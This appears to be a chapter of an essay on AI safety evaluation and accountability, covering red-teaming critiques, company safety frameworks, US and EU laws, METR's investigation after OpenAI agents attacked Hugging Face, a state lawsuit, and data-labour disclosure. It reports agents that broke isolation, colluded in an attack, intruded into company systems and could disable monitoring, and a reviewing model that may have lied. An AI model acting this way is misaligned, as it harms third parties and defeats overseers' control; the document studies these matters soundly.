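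Test results also go out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them, and users change their behavior. If the developer hasn't published who tested which version, and for how long, someone needs the right to request that information.

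### When developers test their own models

A developer that tests its own model decides which tests to run, what to publish and whether to answer follow-up questions. Managers with a launch date to meet may also overrule the testers. Outsiders can judge the published results, but they can't check whether the developer left out worse ones.

Objections to treating such tests as accountability began soon after the DEF CON event of August 2023. Later that year, Friedler, Singh and colleagues (2023) argued in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, written for the New York research institute Data & Society, that red-teaming can find particular flaws but has to accompany other forms of accountability, such as impact assessments and external audits. Many harms depend on how an organisation uses a system, so attacking a chatbot would not reveal, for example, that a housing office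 relies on it to turn people away.

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared industry cases with the research literature. They found that exercises called red-teaming differed in their purpose, what they tested, who took part and what happened to the results. They thought red-teaming might well be useful when done privately, but that offering it as the answer to every risk came close to security theatre, meaning visible precautions that do little to protect anyone. A developer that says "We red-teamed the model" therefore commits itself to almost nothing that an outsider could check.

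The fullest criticism is Data & Society's later report, *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025). Singh and colleagues ask whose interests red-teaming protects, and whether testers are protecting the public or companies are just using it as a resource. They want people to have a say in evaluating AI that goes beyond attacking a finished product. Their interviews and observations are good evidence of how practitioners understand the work, but can't show how often a test leads to a fix. Two of the researchers also worked on the 2023 brief, so the two publications aren't fully independent criticisms.

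These critics object to what developers and governments say the tests achieve, but none of them wants developers to stop testing. Their objection would be much weaker if developers made specific promises that outsiders could enforce.

After a government summit on AI in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will identify catastrophic risks, test for them and respond. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means that much of the shortfall can't be explained by a lack of known methods.

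The gap was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The median score was 20%, while a company that copied the best practice on each point would score 75%. Stelling and colleagues found independent oversight largely absent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. An outside auditor has little to examine if a company hasn't described even an internal check on its safety decisions.

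The wording of the frameworks is also a problem. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, and left unclear who could make or veto the decision. Several measured their risk against their competitors', so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments. Some companies weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful to companies for developing their own risk management than to outsiders for holding the companies accountable.

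The scores rate companies' written policies, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy. The scoring also involved judgement, and one of the researchers had helped write the model framework that supplied the criteria. The policies still matter for accountability, because outsiders can hold a company only to what it has said it will do.

### Laws that rely on developers' own promises

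Legislators have started to give these frameworks legal force. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks can show that they comply with their legal duties by signing a code of practice. Signatories must supply the EU's AI Office with a framework that meets set criteria, as Stelling and colleagues explain. The Act, as adopted in 2024, also lets the European Commission demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On paper, this arrangement passes all four tests. A company may decline to sign the code, but must then show in another way that it complies with the Act.

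California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only inside the company. If a developer violates its own framework, the state can seek up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. As passed in 2025, the law requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors but doesn't require it to use any.

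New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Because SB 53 punishes companies for breaking their promises, lawyers might advise their clients to make vague ones, and most of the frameworks are already vague. A court can tell whether a company kept a promise to stop training when a model reaches a measurable level of hacking ability, but a company can hardly breach a promise to consider appropriate measures. The European code leaves less room for vagueness because it sets criteria that a framework has to meet.

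### An invited evaluator: METR at OpenAI

The most detailed example of an invited evaluator's work came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI let in two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. They spent six days at the company and published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

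METR's investigators got far more information than outsiders can get from a system card. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand records of agents' actions and reasoning, along with over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The investigators could also ask questions, which changed the evidence they received. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but when METR asked how the company had put its data together, it invited the team back to find out. After the second draft identified gaps, OpenAI invited the team back again and provided a fuller set of data.

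They had no right to any of this, however. The terms limited the investigation to seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. They excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's internal investigation, and its plans for preventing a repeat. METR could therefore report at length on what the agents had done, but its task did not include judging whether OpenAI had been careless beforehand or had responded well afterwards. Accountability concerns the company's conduct, most of which was outside the investigation's scope.

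OpenAI also had a say in the published text. It agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the broad scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version, and the team paraphrased others. OpenAI's comments led to changes in emphasis and tone as well as corrections. METR states at the top of the report that, apart from cuts noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. This statement is useful because readers can learn whether METR objects to the cuts without learning what they were.

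METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which it valued at roughly $400,000. This covered only the investigation's computing, but few nonprofits could have paid for that themselves. METR also needs developers to keep inviting it. In a footnote, it says the team knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its substantive conclusions.

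The investigation also depended on OpenAI's technology. Three people didn't have time to read all of the more than a thousand very long records, so they handed much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had lied. The team checked samples by hand and warned that it was less sure of its findings than in simpler cases.

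METR nevertheless called the exercise an excellent precedent, and the exercise did put facts on record that outsiders could not have obtained. According to The Decoder, METR has urged companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones examined in depth, ideally by independent researchers. Until companies accept such a duty, a developer can choose which incidents an evaluator investigates, and METR has no power to penalise anyone.

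### What an auditor would need

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a stronger arrangement, in which outside auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security and check its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions. They could inspect models' internal workings, training processes and records of management decisions, and could interview staff. With that access, they could investigate whether managers had ignored a red team.

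The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify. The lowest of its four levels matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At the second level, auditors see more non-public information and assess risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels. METR, for instance, saw no sign that the records it received from OpenAI had been redacted, but it had to accept the company's assurance that they hadn't been.

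Auditors also need to be free to report bad news, which is difficult when the company they audit chooses and pays them. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and people to wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. An "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by government, could withdraw accreditation from an auditing firm that did poor work.

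The model for that last body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The US Congress created it in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, whose outside auditor had approved its misleading accounts. Financial auditing shows that companies can open confidential records to outsiders and survive, but also that an auditor who depends on a client may fail to protect anyone.

Several of the dozens of people who worked on the proposal belong to organisations that already evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations could gain business if governments adopted it. This conflict of interest doesn't invalidate the argument, but it strengthens the case for the accreditation body. The proposal is also limited as a way to make companies accountable to the public, who might see only a summary or a redacted version of the report. The full report would go to the company's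 board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. The proposal's four categories of risk, which range from misuse to information security, also don't include the pay or treatment of data workers.

### The White House Accord

Six developers have since agreed to hire outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that under the accord a company should have controls to monitor its models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

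The Accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies will also "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee by that date to review compliance.

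The auditors are thus due a month before the standards they might use. Stan points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and then wait a long time for the first report.

Judged by the four tests, the Accord is a modest improvement on inviting an evaluator when it suits the company. It sets up an ongoing relationship, and the auditor is supposed to assess the company's controls, and therefore its conduct as well as its model. But the auditor's access to the necessary records depends on a contract that the company negotiates, and the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. Independent directors can be tough, but a user harmed by a chatbot has no standing before them. The terms described so far don't require anyone to publish an audit.

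The Accord is weakest on consequences. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company that quietly dropped its auditor would risk embarrassing a president who had signed the document. Bovens would count that as an informal consequence, but it depends on how much the president cares. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. These donations make it harder to regard the White House as a disinterested judge of OpenAI.

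The Accord may lead to firmer oversight. Its text says legislators might eventually turn the measures into law, and Trump has said he is considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. There is also public support for more pressure. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that The Straits Times cites, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

### California's subpoena and lawsuit

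California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He did not need an invitation from OpenAI. The subpoena legally requires the company to respond to questions chosen by the state, an obligation METR could not impose.

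On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. His office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If those figures are right, OpenAI had disclosed at most a third of the incidents.

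Even a subpoena may not make a developer disclose everything. California alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and answered largely with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI says that it has dealt constructively with the attorney general's office and made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the suit singles it out for something every major developer has encountered. Unlike METR, the state can take a disputed refusal to a judge.

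The lawsuit could have real consequences, but their size is hard to estimate. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, about the value of the free computing METR used. The penalty could be far larger if the court counted differently, for example by the number of people OpenAI misled. The other remedies may matter more. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to make it give up profits from the practices he considers risky.

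People who defend safety evaluations against the charge of theatre argue that tests create evidence that someone with more power than the tester can act on. The suit gives them some support. Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's own publications, including its October report that some agents inside the company could disable monitoring, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. It also gives the same figure of about 700 attacking agents that METR had published, though the state may have got it elsewhere. OpenAI, too, relies on published evaluations in its defence, citing its technical report and an independent report that it says it commissioned. Without this testing and reporting, a court would have much less to examine.

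But the state could use the evidence only because a separate law allowed it to act. Bonta is relying on rules against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which weren't written for AI evaluation and apply after something has gone wrong. They let a court decide whether OpenAI misled or endangered people, but they provide no routine check on the next model. Most failed tests also wouldn't attract a state's attention the way this one did, with its attack on another company.

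Developers may also learn to test less or say less. A lawyer reading the complaint could conclude that every published finding helps the other side. METR had a similar worry when it edited its report. Brundage and colleagues suggest limited legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established practice and the protection doesn't let companies escape liability. The incentives are different for incidents. Part of California's case rests on the gap between what OpenAI told investigators and what it had made public, and a company that disclosed every incident would have no such gap to explain. But outsiders can discover the gap only if someone can compel the company to produce its records or an employee is willing to reveal them.

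## Do evaluations examine how datasets are produced?

Safety evaluations almost never examine how developers produce their datasets. They measure what a model does. Even the company-wide audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would leave out what data workers earn and how vendors treat them. Critics think more testing can't fix this, because testing a model's outputs can't reveal how people made the data behind it. Developers could publish that information or let someone inspect their records, but few publish it, and the main laws on training data don't require them to.

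### Two models with the same outputs

Imagine two developers who each need 10,000 messages labelled as harassment or not. At 60 messages an hour, the job takes about 167 hours. Developer A pays $15 an hour, or $2,500. It gives the workers written contracts, warns them about the material, and records who labelled what and how they settled disagreements. Developer B pays $1.50 an hour, or $250, warns nobody and keeps no records. If both groups of workers produce identical labels, and the developers use the same code, random settings and other data, they end up with the same model.

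Every test then gives both developers the same result. If 40 of 1,000 attacks succeed against A's model, the same 40 succeed against B's, and a million more attacks wouldn't reveal a difference. Comparing the models' internal workings wouldn't either, because those are identical too.

The point can be put formally. Let *s* be a model's test score and *p* the way people produced its data. A score could establish how the data came about only if some rule *f* gave the right answer for every model:

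p = f(s)

But no such rule exists here, because s_A = s_B while p_A ≠ p_B, and the rule would have to give two different answers for the same score.

Real developers never build two identical models, but the argument only requires that they could, because it concerns what a score can prove. It would fail if bad working conditions always affected a model in ways testers could detect, but a careful worker who needs the money may do excellent work for $1.50 an hour. The argument counts against developers who offer good test results as proof that they built a model responsibly, if "responsibly" includes how they treated the people who made the data. It doesn't count against using output tests to measure outputs.

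### What developers report about labour

The best evidence on what developers disclose comes from *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* by Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025). They collected 186 reports that developers published when they released their models, and 248 later sources, mostly evaluations by outsiders. They searched both sets for seven kinds of social impact, including the labour of producing data and moderating content.

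Each report got a score from 0 to 3 on each subject. A report that didn't mention the subject, or mentioned it only generically, got 0. A vague statement such as "we check for bias" got 1. Concrete information without much explanation of the method got 2, and an account detailed enough to understand properly got 3.

| Subject | Release reports scoring above 0 (of 186) | Share | Third-party results found |
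|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 93 | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 86 | 46% | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 77 | 41% | 154 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65 | 35% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 61 | 33% | 465 |
| Privacy | 32 | 17% | 162 |
| Data and moderation labour | 15 | 8% | 0 |

The 15 release reports that did cover labour mostly gave little detail. The average labour score across all 186 reports was 0.12, and the published average and variance fit only one breakdown: ten reports scored 1, two scored 2 and three scored 3. Only those last three gave a proper account of the labour involved.

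All the points went to six of the 54 developers: Google, OpenAI, Cohere, Alibaba and the research groups Ai2 and BigScience. Meta scored zero across eight releases and Anthropic across nine, although Anthropic had published its crowdworkers' pay in its 2022 red-teaming study.

Reuel and colleagues found that reporting had declined over time, most clearly on environmental costs and bias. The average environmental score was 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for the eleven released in the same quarter of 2025. Labour scores started much lower and also fell. Their average works out at 0.35 for models released in 2022 and 0.06 for those released in the first nine months of 2025. One or two good reports could shift averages this low, but all 33 reports from April to September 2025 scored zero for labour.

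These scores measure how much detail developers disclose, not how well they treat workers. A developer would score 3 if it fully explained how it paid people a dollar an hour, and 0 if it paid generously but disclosed nothing.

The zero for third parties also needs careful interpretation, because Reuel and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed papers and leaderboards that evaluate models, which excluded Fairwork's ratings of vendors and Perrigo's reporting from Kenya. Outsiders can investigate data work, but they can rarely connect a particular workforce to a particular model, because developers seldom name their vendors. A reader who wants to know whether the people who produced a new chatbot's data earned a living wage may find a report on a vendor and a report on the chatbot, but nothing that links the two.

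### Why developers leave it out

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people about the gaps: five from companies, two from nonprofits, two from academia and one from a civil society group. One company employee said evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said their company played down bias in the current political climate. Another employee said the environment had become a touchy subject, so companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing.

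The interviewees said that labour lacks attention and is difficult to measure, and that outsiders depend on what developers choose to reveal about it. Several thought it deserved more attention. Reuel and colleagues conclude that labour and privacy go unreported partly because reliable methods are lacking, whereas environmental reporting shrank because developers stopped prioritising it.

That explanation seems too kind to developers. They don't need a new method to report workers' hourly wage, country and number, all of which Anthropic's researchers reported in 2022. The psychological effects of data work are hard to measure, as the disputed rates of trauma among content moderators show. But Reuel and colleagues themselves list three existing standards for judging this kind of work, including Fairwork's principles and guidance on buying data work from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose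 members include technology companies. A more likely explanation is that neither customers nor regulators have insisted on the information. Ten interviews aren't enough to settle the matter, especially as the researchers found their interviewees through professional contacts.

### One indicator in a hundred

Asking developers directly sometimes yields more information than waiting for them to disclose it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has questioned developers directly since its second edition. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that companies can build many products on.) The index scores each company on 100 indicators, with one point or none for each.

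*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the drop comes from tougher indicators and a different set of companies, but seven of the nine companies assessed in both years also scored lower.

The index's first two editions covered data labour in more detail, with a separate group of indicators. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives the example of whether a developer discloses the wages it pays. The 2025 edition has one indicator for data workers' pay, location and legal protections, limited to the developer's five largest sources of new human-made data. Two other indicators cover what those sources are and what instructions the workers received.

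These three indicators belong to a group of twelve on how developers acquire data, where the average score was 31%. IBM earned all twelve points, AI21 Labs eleven and OpenAI one. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned none, so they failed the labour indicator.

IBM's result seems inconsistent with the other study, in which its release reports scored zero for labour. The two studies may have covered different versions of its models, but how they gathered information probably explains more of the difference. Reuel and colleagues read what companies had published with their models. The index team sent companies a form with a question for every indicator and sample answers, and IBM filled it in. Wan and colleagues found that for 59% of the indicators on how companies build their models, only companies that completed their own form earned any points.

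A form only helps if companies complete it. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford CRFM, the research centre that houses the project.

A point for labour isn't evidence of good treatment, either. Wan and colleagues generally give the point to a developer that explains that a contract forbids disclosure, or that says it lacks the information and names the company that has it. This makes sense for the electricity used by a rented data centre, but it could reward a developer for saying that its labour vendor won't let it discuss wages. The Stanford centre also has partnerships with IBM and Google, though the team says these didn't affect the scores.

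### Datasheets and a document for every stage

Researchers proposed fuller documentation years before the index existed. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested that every dataset should come with a datasheet, like the one an electronics manufacturer supplies with a component. The dataset's creators would explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled the data, and who will maintain it. They would also say who collected the data and how much those people were paid. The same year Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets, which describe the annotators as well as the people whose words they annotated.

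Hutchinson and colleagues wanted a separate document for each stage in a dataset's life, rather than a single one: a specification of what the dataset is for, a design document, a diary of how the team carried out the design, a testing report and a maintenance plan. The diary is the most useful for an outsider because people write it as they work. It could show that workers labelling messages for harassment kept asking about one kind of threat and that a manager told them to ignore it, while a datasheet completed at the end might record only that they labelled the messages.

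Developers have adopted these ideas only in part. Model cards and system cards, which describe the finished model, are now fairly standard. Reuel and colleagues report limited uptake of the other formats, and suggest that developers fear revealing that they trained on data unlawfully. This fear has a basis, since Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors, and a developer that lists its sources may help its opponents build a case against it.

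There are also more ordinary reasons. A datasheet describes one dataset, while a large model may draw on hundreds, some scraped from the web by people who have since moved to other work. The vendor often holds the pay records. Documentation takes up the writing team's time and mostly benefits others, though a model card can at least help sell the model.

### What the disclosure laws require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, whether or not they have signed the EU's code of practice. Developers must use a template, issued by the EU's AI Office in July 2025, to describe their public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data (data generated by other models). They must also explain how they respected copyright and removed illegal content. The template has no questions about who labelled the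 data, where they worked or what they earned.

Wan and colleagues expect the EU summaries to raise future scores on training data, because they aligned their indicators with the EU template's categories. But scores on the labour indicator may not improve, because a developer can complete the summary in full without mentioning data workers.

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. As passed, it requires developers of generative AI to describe twelve items on their websites, including the datasets' sources or owners, whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and when it was collected. The item closest to data work requires developers to describe the types of labels in their datasets, but not the people who applied them.

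Both laws mainly address the concerns of people whose writing, pictures or personal details are in a dataset. Those people had lawyers, publishers and privacy regulators to speak for them. Data workers have a different interest in the same dataset, and neither law gives them much to use in a dispute over pay.

### Is production the right thing to examine?

Defenders of output testing can fairly argue that a model's behavior is what harms users and the people they target. If a chatbot helps a stalker, the victim is harmed even if the annotators had sick pay. Evaluators have limited time, and a fault in a model with a billion users could hurt far more people than a bad contract at one vendor.

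This is a good reason to keep testing outputs, but anyone who accepts it also accepts the critics' main point, that the tests don't examine how datasets are produced. The argument also depends on treating a model's safety and its workers' treatment as separate subjects. Sometimes a single purchase involves both, as when OpenAI paid Sama for the labels used in its toxicity filter.

Testing a model's outputs can reveal some things about its training data. Researchers can get a model to repeat passages it has memorised, which shows that those passages were in the data. They can also estimate from the model's responses whether a particular record was included. If a model performs badly in one language, its training data may have contained little of that language or been carelessly labelled. These tests provide evidence about what a dataset contains, but much weaker evidence about the working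 conditions of the people who produced it.

Suppose half of all datasets come from rushed, underpaid work. Suppose too that a recognisable pattern of errors appears in 30% of models trained on those datasets and in 10% of the others. If a tester finds the pattern, the probability of rushed work rises from 50% to 75%:

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.75

If she doesn't find it, the probability falls only to about 44%. These figures are invented but not unreasonable. If they were roughly right, a bad result would justify asking to see the payroll, but she would learn very little from a clean one. Neither result would help her identify underpaid people who do careful work.

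A third reply is that wages and safety at work are matters for labour law. A labour inspector may be able to enter a workplace, demand records and order back pay, whereas a transparency index can only give a developer a lower score. This is largely right, and disclosure is limited because a developer could publish appalling terms in full and go on using them.

But labour law has gaps where data work is concentrated. Many data workers are independent contractors, whom much of the law doesn't cover. A Kenyan labour inspector has no authority over an American developer that sets the price and the deadline, and she may not know which developer it is. Better disclosure would help her, so the two approaches aren't really alternatives. Labour law also doesn't cover how a developer chose its definition of harassment, or whether it kept a record of workers who disagreed.

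When developers object to disclosure, they usually say it would harm them. In the 2025 index, Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators by saying that the information was proprietary. Google said more specifically that details of training data could help people poison it, by planting material to corrupt a model, and that details of computing power and design could reveal trade secrets. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about data, and that companies that report risks could face more legal claims.

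These are serious reasons not to publish a list of every source, but much weaker reasons to conceal pay, because knowing that annotators earned $15 an hour wouldn't help anyone poison a dataset. Publishing pay does carry some commercial risk. Competitors would learn what a developer was working on from a sudden payment for 500 chemists, and published rates might weaken the developer's bargaining position with its vendors. A developer could avoid most of this risk by publishing pay ranges by country after a delay of some months.

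IBM shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. It published the estimated cost of one model, about $10 million, of which $4 million went on data processing. Google treats that kind of figure as highly confidential. But IBM's example is weaker evidence for what other developers could disclose, because the model was small and IBM sells mainly to other companies, which want assurances about what they're buying. Wan and colleagues found that developers that sell mainly to companies scored about five times as many points as other developers on how they build models. Developers that depend on the public have less to gain from disclosure, since few people choose a chatbot based on who labelled its data.

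### What an inspection would have to check

Where publishing its records would actually harm a developer, it could show them to an inspector in confidence. She would first have to get a list of every dataset that people wrote or labelled for the model, then trace each one from the developer through the vendor and any subcontractor to the workers. Otherwise the developer could show her its best-run project and train the model on other data. One safeguard is to record a digital fingerprint of each file, both when the vendor delivers it and when training begins. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

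Unpaid tests and waiting can reduce workers' hourly earnings well below the stated rate, so the inspector would need payment records and the platform's logs of when workers were signed in to calculate what they earned per hour, including unpaid time. She would also check whether workers had copies of their contracts and whether a non-disclosure agreement stopped them from reporting abuse. If the job involved disturbing material, she would need to know what workers were told before they accepted it, how many hours they spent on the material and whether they lost pay for refusing a task.

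Checking pay is easier in one respect than red-teaming a model, because an inspector with a complete payroll can draw a random sample. If she checks 300 payments and finds none below the promised rate, she can be 95% confident, by the 3/n rule, that no more than about 1% of the payments fall short. She would have to sample from every vendor, because one careless subcontractor could account for all the violations.

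To see how the dataset got its content, an inspector would also want each version of the guidelines, the questions workers asked, the cases they disagreed about and the name of whoever settled each one. The documents that Hutchinson and colleagues proposed would supply most of this. Without them, she would have to reconstruct the decisions from old emails and people's memories, and some of those people would work for a vendor that has since lost the contract.

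Records can be incomplete, and the workers they omit may have the most to complain about. A worker who failed an unpaid test never appears on the payroll, and someone suspended halfway through a project may have no record of their unpaid hours. The inspector would therefore have to interview workers whom the vendor hadn't chosen, and find some through unions or online groups. She would also need a right of entry, which Fairwork lacked when Sama turned down its request to visit.

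## Who decides what counts as harm in a safety dataset, and can contributors share control?

Most safety datasets take their definition of harm from an earlier dataset or from the software that scores a model's replies, and the people who use that definition rarely question it. Tattle, a small civic-technology group in India, instead invited people who had faced online abuse, or had helped others who had, to write safety data and argue about its definitions. It paid them roughly ten times the usual Indian rate for data work. The contributors changed what the data covered, but they gained no power over the companies whose models are tested with it.

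### Where researchers get their definitions

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues looked for interviewees in public collections of red-teaming datasets and papers. They identified 107 suitable people and invited 76, of whom 22 agreed. Twelve had built datasets and ten had reused them. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry accepted, so the study is better evidence about academic researchers than about large developers' own red teams.

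Twenty of the 22 participants thought of red-teaming as a search through the space of all possible prompts, and they looked for efficient ways to find the ones that break a model. The other two came from language research and treated it as classification, which means recognising content that somebody has already defined as bad. A search also needs a rule for recognising success, and the participants got their rules in different ways.

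Many dataset builders took their definition of harm from an existing dataset, such as AdvBench, a list of about 500 harmful requests, or BeaverTails, which sorts harmful questions into 14 categories. Reusing these datasets makes results easier to compare with earlier papers, but it also carries over their creators' view of harm. Some builders edited what they took. One kept mainly requests for illegal acts because fake news about celebrities seemed less severe. Another deleted 100 copyright prompts from the HarmBench benchmark because he disagreed with its definition of a copyright violation.

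People who built safety datasets from scratch usually chose categories from a published list of risks. One team making a dataset about stigmas asked people for examples and read papers, then kept the examples that looked reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States.

Four participants collected real exchanges between people and chatbots, some of them from competitions. One set 22 categories of harm in advance. Another read the conversations first, then sorted them into six groups. This second approach makes unexpected harms easier to notice but leaves more to the researcher's judgement.

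None of the 22 had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science. They also tended to assess risk for people in general, without asking whether a reply might be worse for a child or an older person.

Two of the same researchers later checked whether published work follows this pattern. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others adopted a definition from earlier work or relied on the output of the model that scored the replies. The review leaves out most industry reports, but it suggests that the 22 interviewees were fairly typical of academic red-teamers.

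### Good data and harmful replies

Participants mostly judged a dataset by how much it covered and how varied its prompts were. Several were disappointed by the datasets they had reused. One said that BeaverTails lists more than 100 harmful actions but that most of its sentences reword the same ones. Another considered his own dataset representative because it had examples from every category in a well-known taxonomy, which is true only if the taxonomy leaves nothing out. A participant who ran competitions was more cautious and said, "You can never say this is representative".

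They found it harder to decide whether a reply was harmful. It was unclear whether an attack had succeeded if the model gave made-up bomb-making instructions, or if it refused at first and then helped anyway. One researcher working abroad didn't know how to treat prompts about smoking cannabis, because the law was different at home.

Most participants used software to decide which replies were harmful, because there were too many to read. One competition had produced more than two million chats. Some programs only look for certain words, some are classifiers trained to recognise unsafe text, and some are general language models instructed to act as judges. Eight participants involved people at some stage, often students or colleagues, and most had no particular criteria for choosing them. Labs that rely on a commercial model also risk losing access to it. OpenAI cut off one participant's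 lab because the lab's red-teaming produced harmful text.

Wan and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by giving eight automatic judges the same 1,040 replies from two of Meta's Llama models. The judges all agreed on 928 replies and split on the other 112, so the attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge.

Two automated tools ranked Llama-2 and Llama-3 in opposite orders for safety. HarmBench's classifier rated 4.4% of Llama-2's replies and 1.9% of Llama-3's as harmful, although that difference could be chance. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. When one of the researchers labelled the replies herself, she found little difference, 4.2% against 5.0%. Her labels are one person's judgement, but they show where both tools went wrong. HarmBench's classifier had missed many fake news stories and reviews written by Llama-3. OpenAI's tool had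 no category for misinformation and flagged refusals that merely mentioned bombs.

A judge can distort a comparison even if it is equally accurate on both models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain this with a formula. Let *α* be the true success rate, *TPR* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *FPR* the share of harmless replies that it wrongly counts as successes. Then:

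expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

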